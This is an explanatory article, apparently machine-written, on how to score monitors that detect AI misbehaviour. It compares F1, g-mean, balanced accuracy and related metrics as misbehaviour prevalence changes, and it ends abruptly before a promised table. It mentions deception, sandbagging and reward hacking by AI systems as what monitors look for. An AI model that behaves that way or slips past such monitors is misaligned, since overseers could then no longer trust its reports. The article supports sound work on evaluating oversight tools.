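# Scoring misbehaviour monitors when misbehaviour is rare or common: the geometric mean of TPR and TNR compared with F1

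## What does a misbehaviour monitor get right and wrong, and how is it scored?

A misbehaviour monitor is a classifier, often a language model, that reads a record of what an AI system did and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system misbehaved. Misbehaviour can mean deception, flattering a user at the expense of the truth, sandbagging (doing worse on a test than the system could), or reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without properly doing it). Developers want monitors because AI systems now make many decisions that are hard for people to supervise directly.

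Researchers score a monitor by comparing its answers with the truth on a set of transcripts and reducing the comparison to a number. Several such scores are in use, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same monitor. The F1 score, a standard choice in machine learning, changes with how often the monitored system misbehaves. The geometric mean of the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches and the share of clean transcripts it doesn't flag is unaffected by that frequency. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the summary of a study by Guan and colleagues, reports the square of this geometric mean, and several later papers do the same.

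### What the monitor reads, and who knows the truth

Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (their working, in more or less ordinary language) before they act or answer. A monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or every message. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors restricted to actions and answers. A score therefore applies only to a particular monitor with a particular view of a particular system. OpenAI uses the score both to compare monitors and to compare how readable different systems are (their "monitorability").

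Scoring also requires a true label for each transcript that doesn't come from the monitor. OpenAI gets these labels in three ways across its 13 evaluations. The first is to measure a property of the output directly, as in a coding task where a reliable check shows whether the model hacked its reward. The second uses tasks with only a few valid solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the paths, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. The third is to change one thing in the model's environment, see whether its behaviour changes, and test whether the monitor can find the reason in the chain of thought.

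Interventions give only weak labels for individual responses. Suppose experimenters add a cue towards a certain answer to the prompt, and the model gives that answer in 60% of runs with the cue and 20% of runs without it. The cue raised the rate by 40 points, so it influenced at least 40/60, or two thirds, of the cued answers in the runs that included it. The experimenters can't tell which ones, because any one of these answers might have been the same without the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore uses only the fraction, on the basis that a useful monitor should flag at least that share of the cued answers. The true positive rate in such a study is an estimate based on a lower bound, not a count of confirmed cases.

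### Four outcomes

This example assumes that every label is certain. An AI system produced 1,000 transcripts and misbehaved in 100 of them. Those 100 are the positives, and the other 900 are the negatives. The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of all transcripts that are positives, here 0.10. The monitor flags 80 of the positives and wrongly flags 90 of the negatives.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
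|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour took place | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| No misbehaviour | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The monitor can make two kinds of error. A false negative is misbehaviour that the monitor misses. A false positive is a false alarm, which takes up somebody's time or interrupts honest work. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors built on language models, reports both errors as rates. Its miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to identify (20/100, or 0.20, in the example), and its false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags (90/900, or 0.10). The benchmark covers safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task but not its purpose.

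The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the miss rate, and the true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false alarm rate (also called the false positive rate, or FPR). Every other score in the table below combines the same four counts. The last column gives the results for a monitor that never flags anything.

| Score | Calculation | Example monitor | Monitor that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
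| TPR (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 | 0.80 | 0 |
| TNR (specificity) | TN / (TN + FP) = 810/900 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 | 0.47 | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all = 890/1,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160/270 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| G-mean | √(TPR × TNR) | 0.849 | 0 |
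| G-mean² | TPR × TNR | 0.72 | 0 |

Precision is probably the surprising entry. The monitor wrongly flags only one clean transcript in ten, yet more than half of its flags are false alarms. Clean transcripts outnumber those with misbehaviour nine to one, so a tenth of the clean transcripts (90) is more than four fifths of those with misbehaviour (80).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are (TP + FP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP. Their average is (2TP + FP + FN)/(2TP), and the reciprocal of that is the formula in the table. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so the example monitor gets 0.59 rather than the ordinary average of 0.635. The formula does not use the 810 true negatives.

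Balanced accuracy and g-mean are almost equal here because the two rates, 0.80 and 0.90, are close together. G-mean² is much lower than both only because squaring a number between zero and one makes it smaller. On a single test, it ranks monitors exactly as g-mean does. But a g-mean² of 0.72 in one paper and a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in another don't show that the second monitor is better, since the monitor in this example gets both scores.

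Papers on chain-of-thought monitoring also differ in what they put into the product. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes the plain version, sensitivity times specificity. In studies with interventions there are two sorts of negative, however. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) counts as positives the cases where a nudge shifted the model's behaviour. Its negatives are the cases where the nudge was present and the behaviour did not shift, and the control runs, which contain no nudge although the monitor hears that there was one. The paper computes a TNR for each sort and then takes

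g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR with nudge × TNR without nudge).

The 900 negatives in the example could consist of 800 control runs and 100 runs with an ineffective nudge, with 40 of the 90 false alarms in the first group and 50 in the second. The TNRs would then be 0.95 and 0.50. Pooling the groups still gives a TNR of 0.90 and a g-mean² of 0.72, but the split formula gives 0.55. The score is lower because good results on the many easy controls no longer hide the monitor's failures on the harder negatives.

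### Why accuracy will not do

Accuracy, the score most people would think of first, is the share of all answers that are correct. The example monitor catches 80 of the 100 instances of misbehaviour, but its accuracy is 0.89, lower than the 0.90 of a monitor that never flags anything and so catches none.

Compared with a monitor that never flags, the working monitor gains one correct answer for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. It is more accurate only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, and here it has 80 true positives and 90 false positives. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, the two monitors are equally accurate when there are eight negatives for every positive. If the proportion of negatives is higher than that, the monitor that never flags is more accurate.

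The problem is old and not specific to AI systems. Kubat, Holte and Matwin (1997), in *Learning When Negative Examples Abound*, repeat a case from medicine in which a specialist reached 64% accuracy in a domain where 80% of the examples belonged to one class. He could have reached 80% by giving every patient the most common answer. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, found something similar in programs that label words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so programs that always called it a noun were about 90% accurate on it. Their F1 on the word was also high, at about 0.95, because with nouns as the positive class, always guessing "noun" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90.

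### F1 and document retrieval

F1 comes from the study of search systems. A user sends a request, the system returns some documents from a collection, and a panel of experts has judged beforehand which documents are relevant. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the *Evaluation* chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, wanted a single number for how well the returned set matches the relevant set. He divided the number of documents in only one of the two sets by the sum of the sets' sizes. He called the result E, for which smaller is better, and F1 is 1 − E.

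In the running example, the relevant set is the 100 transcripts with misbehaviour and the returned set is the 170 flagged transcripts. The mismatch consists of 20 misses and 90 false alarms, so E = 110/270 = 0.41 and F1 = 0.59, the same answer as before.

Van Rijsbergen also allowed for users who value recall and precision unequally. The weight β is how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision, so F1 is the case β = 1. The example monitor's recall is higher than its precision, so it would score 0.70 with β = 2 and 0.51 with β = ½.

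F uses precision rather than the false positive rate, which retrieval researchers call fallout. Van Rijsbergen argued that in a large collection nearly all the documents are non-relevant, so fallout is roughly the number of non-relevant documents returned, divided by a constant. Ignoring the constant, which doesn't affect comparisons, leaves only the number of bad results to set against the number of good ones, and precision already does this. This is sensible for a search engine, because its users don't care how many irrelevant documents it left out. As Powers puts it, the irrelevant documents "do not concern us at all", and the number of true negatives can grow from zero to almost everything without changing F.

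The argument depends on its setting, as van Rijsbergen seems to have known. He remarked that the same construction would work for recall and fallout, so the mathematics doesn't require precision. He also warned that a direct comparison between collections with different shares of relevant documents must account for those shares to show which system retrieves better. The measure still became popular, which Powers attributes to MUC and TREC, two series of competitions in text processing and retrieval. Powers adds that the letter F came from confusion with another function in van Rijsbergen's book.

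### G-mean and the oil slicks

The geometric mean entered machine learning through a detection problem much closer to monitoring, finding oil slicks in satellite radar images. Kubat and colleagues had one data set with 21 slicks and 350 look-alikes or other negatives, and another with 24 slicks and 400 negatives. In the first, a program that never reported a slick would have been right 94% of the time. They wanted a program that recognised both classes, so they chose the geometric mean, which is high only when TPR and TNR are both high and not far apart.

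They say they chose the g-mean because it was "consistent with the requirements of our customer", and they expected most of their ideas to hold under other criteria. They mention the F-measure as a respectable alternative and do not argue against it, so preferring g-mean to F1 for monitors today requires other grounds.

What Kubat and colleagues did show is how much the choice of score can matter once a program uses it to learn. Their algorithm, SHRINK, takes each measured attribute in turn and begins with the smallest interval of values that contains all the positive examples. It then trims the interval from one end or the other, records the g-mean at every step, and keeps the interval with the best one. The final classifier is a weighted vote of these intervals. On the first set of oil slicks, SHRINK's g-mean stayed between 67% and 68% as the researchers raised the number of negatives from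 140 to 350, while that of C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, fell from 66.5% to 48.2%. (On the second set C4.5 stayed ahead throughout, so SHRINK was no general remedy, and its designers did not claim that it was.)

Then they ran the same algorithm on the same data and changed only the score that steered it, from g-mean to "mean accuracy". Whenever negatives outnumbered positives by more than three to one, and sooner in some data sets, SHRINK ended up labelling every example negative, which made it 100% correct on the negatives and 0% correct on the positives. "Mean accuracy" presumably refers to the overall share of correct answers, since an average of the two class rates would not explain why the class ratio mattered.

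## How does each score change when misbehaviour becomes rarer or more common?

The example monitor has an F1 of 0.59 when the system misbehaves in one transcript out of ten. If the system misbehaves in only one out of a hundred, the monitor's F1 falls to 0.14, even though it still catches 80% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of the clean transcripts. Its balanced accuracy and g-mean both stay at about 0.85. This calculation and those below assume that the monitor's two rates stay fixed as prevalence changes, which may not be true of real monitors.

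### From counts to rates

Let N be the number of transcripts and π the prevalence, so that there are πN positives and (1 − π)N negatives. The four counts are then

TP = TPR × πN
FN = (1 − TPR) × πN
FP = (1 − TNR) × (1 − π)N
TN = TNR × (1 − π)N

These four lines are enough to rewrite any score in terms of prevalence and the two rates, as Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, does for a long list of them. For F1, start from 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and substitute:

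F1 = 2·TPR·πN / [2·TPR·πN + (1 − TNR)(1 − π)N + (1 − TPR)·πN]

Every term contains N, so N cancels. The first and last terms of the denominator both contain π, and 2·TPR + 1 − TPR = 1 + TPR, so

F1 = 2π·TPR / [π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)].

With the example monitor at π = 0.1, this is 0.16 / (0.18 + 0.09) = 0.59, as before. The blog post *CoT monitorability*, which explains the choice of g-mean for misbehaviour monitors, derives the same formula using precision.

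The same substitution in TPR gives (TPR × πN) / πN, where πN cancels. In TNR, (1 − π)N cancels in the same way. Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and g-mean depend only on these two rates, so prevalence does not affect them. Prevalence does not cancel in F1, because its denominator adds false positives, which come from the negatives, to true positives and false negatives, which come from the positives.

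A second form of the equation shows where prevalence acts. Write r for the number of negatives per positive, (1 − π)/π, and FPR for 1 − TNR. Turning the formula upside down and simplifying gives

2/F1 = 1 + (1 + r·FPR) / TPR.

In the example r is 9, so 2/F1 = 1 + 1.9/0.8 = 3.375 and F1 = 0.59. Prevalence appears only in r, and r appears only multiplied by the false positive rate. This product, r·FPR, is the number of false alarms per instance of misbehaviour (90/100 in the example). A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore has the same F1 at every prevalence, 2·TPR/(1 + TPR), which is 0.89 for a TPR of 0.80. Powers gives an equivalent equation in an earlier paper, *Evaluation*, which has the same title as van Rijsbergen's chapter.

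### The example monitor at five prevalences

| Prevalence | False alarms per 100 positives | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 9,990 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning*, which uses the same two rates, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) report the same fall in F1, from 0.842 at a prevalence of 0.5 to 0.016 at 0.001. They also recomputed 22 scores after lowering the prevalence from 0.10 to 0.01. Eleven of them, including balanced accuracy and g-mean, stayed the same, and the other eleven changed.

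F1 falls very unevenly as misbehaviour becomes rarer. For the example monitor, it drops by only 0.04 between a prevalence of 0.9 and one of 0.5, so two studies of systems that both misbehave often can compare F1 scores with little distortion. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (Balayla, 2021) identifies the prevalence at which the curve of precision against prevalence bends most sharply, √FPR / (√TPR + √FPR), and shows that F1 at a prevalence of 1 is never more than 1.5 times its value at that point. Below that point, the loss has no such limit. This monitor's bend is at a prevalence of 0.26, where F1 is 0.77 against a maximum of 0.89.

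F1 falls to half its maximum when r·FPR equals 1 + TPR, at a prevalence of FPR / (1 + TPR + FPR), or about 0.05 for the example monitor. At much lower prevalences, F1 is roughly 2π·TPR/FPR, so it becomes about ten times smaller when misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer.

If a monitor raises fewer false alarms, its F1 still falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer, but the drop comes at a lower prevalence. With a TPR and TNR of 0.99, F1 falls to half its maximum only at a prevalence of 0.005. *CoT monitorability* uses a monitor with these rates as an example and reports an F1 of 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.33 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. The second number looks like a mistake, since the post's formula gives 0.66. With that correction, two equally readable models still get very different scores, but the gap is about half as large as the post suggests.

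### A monitor that flags everything

An always-flag monitor has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2π / [2π + (1 − π)] = 2π / (1 + π).

At a prevalence of 0.9, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, which is higher than the example monitor's 0.88, even though it doesn't distinguish misbehaviour from other behaviour. Its g-mean is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5 at every prevalence.

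A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 at a prevalence of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.2, as *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) shows. Its F1 falls to 0.18 at a prevalence of 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.01. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than flagging everything when prevalence is 0.5 but much better when it is 0.01, so readers need to know the prevalence to interpret the score.

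The formula is a special case of a more general one, for a monitor that ignores the transcripts and flags a random share q of them. Its TPR and FPR are both q, so the F1 formula reduces to 2πq / (π + q), the harmonic mean of π and q. This always increases with q, so a monitor with no information about the transcripts maximises its F1 by flagging all of them, and that maximum rises as misbehaviour becomes more common. Powers reports that developers of language-processing programs commonly raised their F-scores by making the programs guess, where a principled statistical method would have scored lower. His "water" example is the always-flag monitor at π = 0.9, with nouns in place of misbehaviour.

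### Prevalence and true negatives are separate problems

F1 depends on prevalence and leaves out true negatives. Critics often mention these two properties together, but other scores can have either one without the other.

| Score | Uses true negatives? | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | No | No |
| F1 | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Yes | Yes |
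| Balanced accuracy, g-mean | Yes | No |

Including true negatives in a score does not by itself make it independent of prevalence. Accuracy includes them, but it equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·TNR, so it changes with the prevalence π. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the monitor's answers and the true labels, uses all four counts. In the tutorial by Baygin and colleagues, it falls from 0.704 to 0.074 over the same range of prevalence as F1.

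Baygin and colleagues use another calculation to show the effect of leaving true negatives out of F1. They fix 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and raise the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. For a monitor, this is the change from flagging all ten clean transcripts to flagging ten out of 10,010. F1 stays at 0.900 throughout, while the g-mean rises from 0 to 0.95.

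Unlike in the previous table, F1 doesn't change here as prevalence falls from 0.91 to 0.01, because the false positive rate falls just enough to keep r·FPR at 10/100. F1 depends on the number of false alarms per instance of misbehaviour. It therefore changes with prevalence if the false alarm rate is fixed, but if the number of false alarms is fixed, it stays the same however many clean transcripts the monitor gets right.

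On a single test set, F1 reflects true negatives indirectly. The number of negatives is fixed, so one fewer true negative means one more false positive, and false positives are included in F1. This defence of F1 holds for a limited comparison: if two monitors catch the same amount of misbehaviour on one test set, and more than none, the one that flags more clean transcripts has the lower F1. Powers rejects the defence, objecting that it is indirect and that the other counts can't be recovered from precision and recall when there are no true positives.

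Christen and colleagues give an example with a fixed test set of 300 positives and 700 negatives. Two classifiers both have an F1 of 0.77, although the first wrongly flags 100 negatives and the second only 12. This is weaker evidence against F1 than it looks, because the second classifier also misses 55 more positives, and any single score that combines two kinds of error will be the same for some classifiers that make different errors. The comparison across test sets with different proportions of positives is stronger evidence against F1.

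### Naming "clean" the positive class

Which class counts as positive is a convention. Someone could describe the example monitor as a detector of clean transcripts that clears 830 of them, 810 correctly. The true negatives then become true positives, and the two kinds of error change places:

F1 (clean) = 2 × 810 / (2 × 810 + 20 + 90) = 1,620 / 1,730 = 0.94.

The monitor, transcripts and answers are the same as before, when F1 was 0.59. Balanced accuracy and g-mean don't change, because the relabelling only swaps TPR and TNR, and both scores weight the two equally.

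| Prevalence | F1 (misbehaviour positive) | F1 (clean positive) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

F1 is high for whichever class is common, which is what Powers means when he calls it biased towards the majority class. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the labels raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984, and they conclude that every F1 value needs a statement of which class is positive. According to *Evaluation*, statisticians have long used the two versions of F1 together, calling them the specific agreement for positives and for negatives.

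### Why macro-F1 does not help

Averaging the two versions gives macro-F1, the last column of the table. It treats the classes symmetrically and uses the true negatives. Many researchers choose it because one class is much larger than the other. But it falls from 0.85 to 0.48 as misbehaviour goes from half of all transcripts to one in a thousand, and also falls when misbehaviour becomes very common.

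Averaging the F1 for misbehaviour and the F1 for clean transcripts gives the two classes equal weight, but each F1 still depends on prevalence because its false positives come from the other class and become more numerous as that class grows. When prevalence falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the F1 for misbehaviour drops by 0.58 and the F1 for clean transcripts rises by only 0.01, so the average falls too.

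*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) turns this into a formal test. To pass, a score must stay the same when we multiply all the counts for one true class by a constant, which changes the class's size but not the proportion of errors within it. Balanced accuracy and its geometric counterpart, which for two classes is the g-mean, pass the test, but macro-F1 fails. (A second score, also called macro-F1, is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall over the classes. It fails too, and it gives the example monitor 0.78 where the usual version gives 0.76.) Macro-F1 was the most frequent choice in the 42 overviews of language-processing competitions that Opitz examined, and only about a tenth of those overviews gave what he considers a sensible argument for their score.

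F1 can also be made independent of prevalence. Opitz suggests reweighting the classes to equal size before computing a score, and *Evaluation* gets the same result by setting the class ratio to 1. F1 then becomes 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR), which is 0.84 for the example monitor at any prevalence. Wanting a score that is independent of prevalence is therefore not enough reason to choose the g-mean over F1. A drawback of the reweighted F1 is that it gives the always-flag monitor 0.67.

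### Powers's critique and the reply

Powers has further complaints about F1. One concerns what it is a proportion *of*. Recall is a share of the positives and precision a share of the flags. F1 divides the true positives by the average of the number of positives and the number of flags, in the example 80 / 135, and there is no set of 135 transcripts for this to be a share of. The construction makes sense for two human annotators of equal standing, whose labels are both imperfect samples of the same thing. It makes less sense when one set of labels is the truth and the other is on trial. It also makes averages of F1 over several tasks hard to interpret, or as Powers puts it, "we don't know what we are talking about". (He also objects that 1 − F1 is not a proper mathematical distance, which matters for clustering and hardly at all for monitors.)

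He prefers informedness to F1. Informedness is another name for Youden's J, and it is 0 for any monitor that guesses. He thinks there is always something better than F1, but concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class.

The case for F1 begins with that concession. Hand and Christen's *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* describes a task in which true negatives are of no interest. Record linkage means finding the pairs of records in two databases that refer to the same person. Two identical databases of 1,000 people produce a million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are matches and 999,000 are not. Doubling the size of both databases doubles the matches and roughly quadruples the non-matches. Nearly all the true negatives are pairs that nobody would have confused, so their number depends more on the size of the databases than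 on the skill of the program.

Monitoring can have the same problem. Suppose someone adds 9,000 trivially harmless transcripts to the running example and the monitor flags none of them. The TNR rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the g-mean from 0.85 to 0.89, although the monitor is no better at classifying difficult transcripts. F1 stays at 0.59 because it leaves out true negatives, which protects it against this kind of padding.

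Christen and colleagues, who make this defence of F1, consider the score suitable only when the negative class is of no interest at all. Their counterexample is cancer screening, where people without cancer have a strong interest in being told so. Similarly, a monitor's false alarms would interrupt honest work. F1 counts those interruptions, but it doesn't show what share of the honest work they affect. Someone who only reviews flags may not need that share, and has more use for precision.

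Hand and Christen also object that F1 lets the relative importance of recall and precision vary with the method under evaluation. F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which the ratio of the two weights is the number of positives to the number of flags. For the example monitor this is 100 to 170, so recall has a weight of 0.37. For a stricter monitor that flagged 50 of the same transcripts, recall would have a weight of 0.67. They argue that the user should decide the relative importance of the two, and they recommend comparing methods only at thresholds that produce equal numbers of flags. The objection applies only if F1 is read as this kind of average, since the harmonic mean always weights the two reciprocals equally. The weights do give another way to read the table of prevalences, though. At a prevalence of 0.001 the example monitor raises about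 101 flags per instance of misbehaviour, so recall has a weight of 1%.

They add in a footnote that comparing linkage results across different data sets is generally not meaningful. Their defence of F1 therefore applies only to comparing methods on the same data. It does not cover a study that uses one monitor to compare several AI systems with different rates of misbehaviour, even if nobody is interested in the true negatives.

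## Which monitor, and which threshold, does each score select?

Developers choosing among several monitors usually keep the one with the best score. If the score is F1, the winner can depend on how common misbehaviour is in the test set, even when each monitor's error rates stay the same. With balanced accuracy or g-mean, the winner is the same at every prevalence, although the best monitor by one of these scores is sometimes not the best by the other.

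The point at which F1 changes its winner follows from the equation 2/F1 = 1 + (1 + r·FPR)/TPR, where r is the number of negatives per positive. Two monitors, A and B, have the same F1 when

(1 + r·FPR_A) / TPR_A = (1 + r·FPR_B) / TPR_B.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in r gives

r* = (TPR_A − TPR_B) / (FPR_A·TPR_B − FPR_B·TPR_A),

and the corresponding prevalence is π* = 1/(1 + r*).

Let A be the monitor with the higher TPR. The formula gives a positive r* only if FPR_A/TPR_A is larger than FPR_B/TPR_B, which means that A raises more false alarms for each positive it catches. A then has the higher F1 above π*, and B has the higher F1 below it. If A has the lower ratio, its F1 is higher at every prevalence. For example, the example monitor (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.10) has a higher F1 at every prevalence than a monitor with a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.08, even though its FPR is higher.

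The always-flag monitor has a TPR and an FPR of 1. Comparing it with the example monitor gives r* = 0.20 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.29 and π* = 0.78. At that prevalence, both monitors have an F1 of 0.875. If more than 78% of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, which could happen in a test built to provoke it, F1 selects the always-flag monitor.

### Two judges with opposite strengths

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives a less extreme case. The paper discusses how to choose a "judge", a classifier that decides whether a model's response has some property, such as violating a safety policy. It compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which are violations. The g-means in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

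| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| TNR | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| G-mean | 0.81 | 0.72 |

F1, macro-F1 and accuracy are higher for B, and balanced accuracy and g-mean are higher for A. The crossing formula gives r* = 0.19 / 0.0247 = 7.7, so the judges have equal F1 at a prevalence of about 0.115. The test set's prevalence is 0.083, which is below that point. With 15% violations, A would have the higher F1, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for B.

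Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while B catches 47 and raises 69. Choosing A therefore means 16 more catches and 64 more false alarms, which the two scores weigh differently. F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of actual violations and flagged responses, which is 94/199 for B. Switching to A adds 32 to the numerator and 80 to the denominator. Since 32/80 is 0.40, less than B's F1 of 0.47, the switch lowers F1. A is well ahead on balanced accuracy because the 16 extra catches are 19% of all violations, while the 64 extra false alarms are only 7% of all clean responses.

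B's lead on F1 is very small. If B had caught three fewer violations, A would have won on F1 as well.

Collot and colleagues treat A as the correct choice because they use judges to compare how often different models violate the policy. If a model violates it in a share x of its responses, a judge flags a share TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x). The difference between two models' flagged shares is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J. With A, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.1 points, and with B as 4.9.

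This is a good argument for J, and so for balanced accuracy, but it leaves out sampling noise. With unlimited responses, any judge with a J above 0 would rank the models correctly, so the choice of judge affects the ranking only because samples are finite. B's results are less noisy because it flags fewer responses. At a prevalence of 0.083, A flags 19.6% of responses and B flags 11.6%, so the standard deviations of a single verdict are 0.40 and 0.32. Dividing J by these gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, which are almost equal. For models that violate the policy in about 2% of responses, B is slightly better (1.76 against 1.69). So A is better for ranking models only if violations are common enough, and the prevalence in the published example is close to the point where the two judges do equally well.

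In their second example, a fifth of the responses are violations. Judge A has a TPR of 0.25 and a TNR of 0.975, while judge B has a TPR of 0.20 and no false alarms. Accuracy is higher for B (0.84 against 0.83), but this time F1 is higher for A (0.37 against 0.33), as is balanced accuracy. B's F1 is 0.33 at every prevalence because it has no false alarms. A's F1 falls as violations become rarer, and is lower than B's when fewer than one in eleven responses are violations.

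### A simulation of judge selection

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios to see how often the choice of score matters. Each scenario has three judges, with random TPRs and FPRs between 0 and 1, and five models, with random true violation rates between 1% and 50%. Each judge estimates every model's violation rate from a sample of responses, and the best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of models correctly. Separately, each judge labels a test set with known answers, and the researchers check whether the judge with the top score on that test set is also the best at ranking.

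| Score used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Picking a judge at random would succeed about a third of the time, so even F1 is useful here. Balanced accuracy also came first or tied for first when the researchers made violations in the test set rarer. The order of the other scores is less stable. In the appendix, where the number of responses per model varies, balanced accuracy is typically only 2 to 5 points ahead of F1 and macro-F1. It is more than 10 points ahead of accuracy when that number is moderate or large, which reverses the order of F1 and accuracy in the table.

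The write-up's main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The text also says that choosing by accuracy or F1 produces roughly 30–50% more ranking error than choosing by balanced accuracy, but the losses in the table are about 100% and 185% larger.

A bigger limitation is that the simulation draws TPR and FPR independently and uniformly, so half of the judges are more likely to flag a clean response than a violation. In one scenario out of eight, all three judges are like this. Such judges tend to rank models in the wrong order, and a judge that flags nearly everything can still have a respectable F1. Some of balanced accuracy's advantage probably comes from rejecting judges that no developer would have shortlisted. The simulation doesn't show how large the advantage is among reasonably good judges, such as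 the two in the first example.

The researchers didn't test g-mean either. Any judge worse than chance has a g-mean below 0.5, so selecting by g-mean should also rule out many of the bad judges, but we can't assume that the results for balanced accuracy hold for g-mean.

### The best threshold for each score

The choice of score can also change how a single monitor behaves. In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) looked for the best straight boundary between two classes of simulated points. The boundaries that maximised F1, accuracy and the Matthews correlation ran at completely different angles.

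For most monitors the boundary is a threshold. The monitor gives each transcript a number, such as a suspicion rating from 0 to 100, and flags the transcript if the number reaches the threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) points out that the threshold is the only thing left to choose once the monitor and the test set are fixed. A lower threshold gives a higher TPR and a lower TNR. The ROC curve shows the available combinations by plotting TPR against FPR. Prevalence doesn't affect this curve if the ratings of positives and of negatives keep the same distributions, but it can affect which point on the curve is best.

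We can find the best point by starting with a high threshold and lowering it a little, so that the monitor flags one more thin slice of transcripts. If the slice contains a share *a* of all the positives and a share *b* of all the negatives, its likelihood ratio is *a*/*b*. For example, a slice with 3% of the positives and 1% of the negatives has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Flagging the slice raises TPR by *a* and lowers TNR by *b*. Balanced accuracy therefore improves when *a* is larger than *b*, so the best threshold is where the likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, has fallen to 1.

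For g-mean, flagging the next slice changes the product from TPR × TNR to (TPR + *a*)(TNR − *b*). Ignoring the tiny term *ab*, this is an improvement if the slice's likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, is larger than TPR/TNR. The best threshold is where the two ratios are equal. If the monitor's TPR is already higher than its TNR, the next slice needs a likelihood ratio above 1, whereas a ratio below 1 can be enough if its TPR is lower.

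F1 is 2TP / (positives + flags), the same fraction as for the two judges. If a share *p* of the transcripts in the slice are positives, flagging the slice adds an average of 2*p* per transcript to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, so the best threshold is a probability of misbehaviour equal to half the best F1 the monitor can reach (F1*/2). Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014) prove this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* for monitors whose outputs are accurate probabilities, along with an equivalent rule for any other kind of rating. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never a probability above 0.5.

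Dividing the likelihood ratio by r gives the odds that a transcript in the slice contains misbehaviour. This table compares the rules using those odds.

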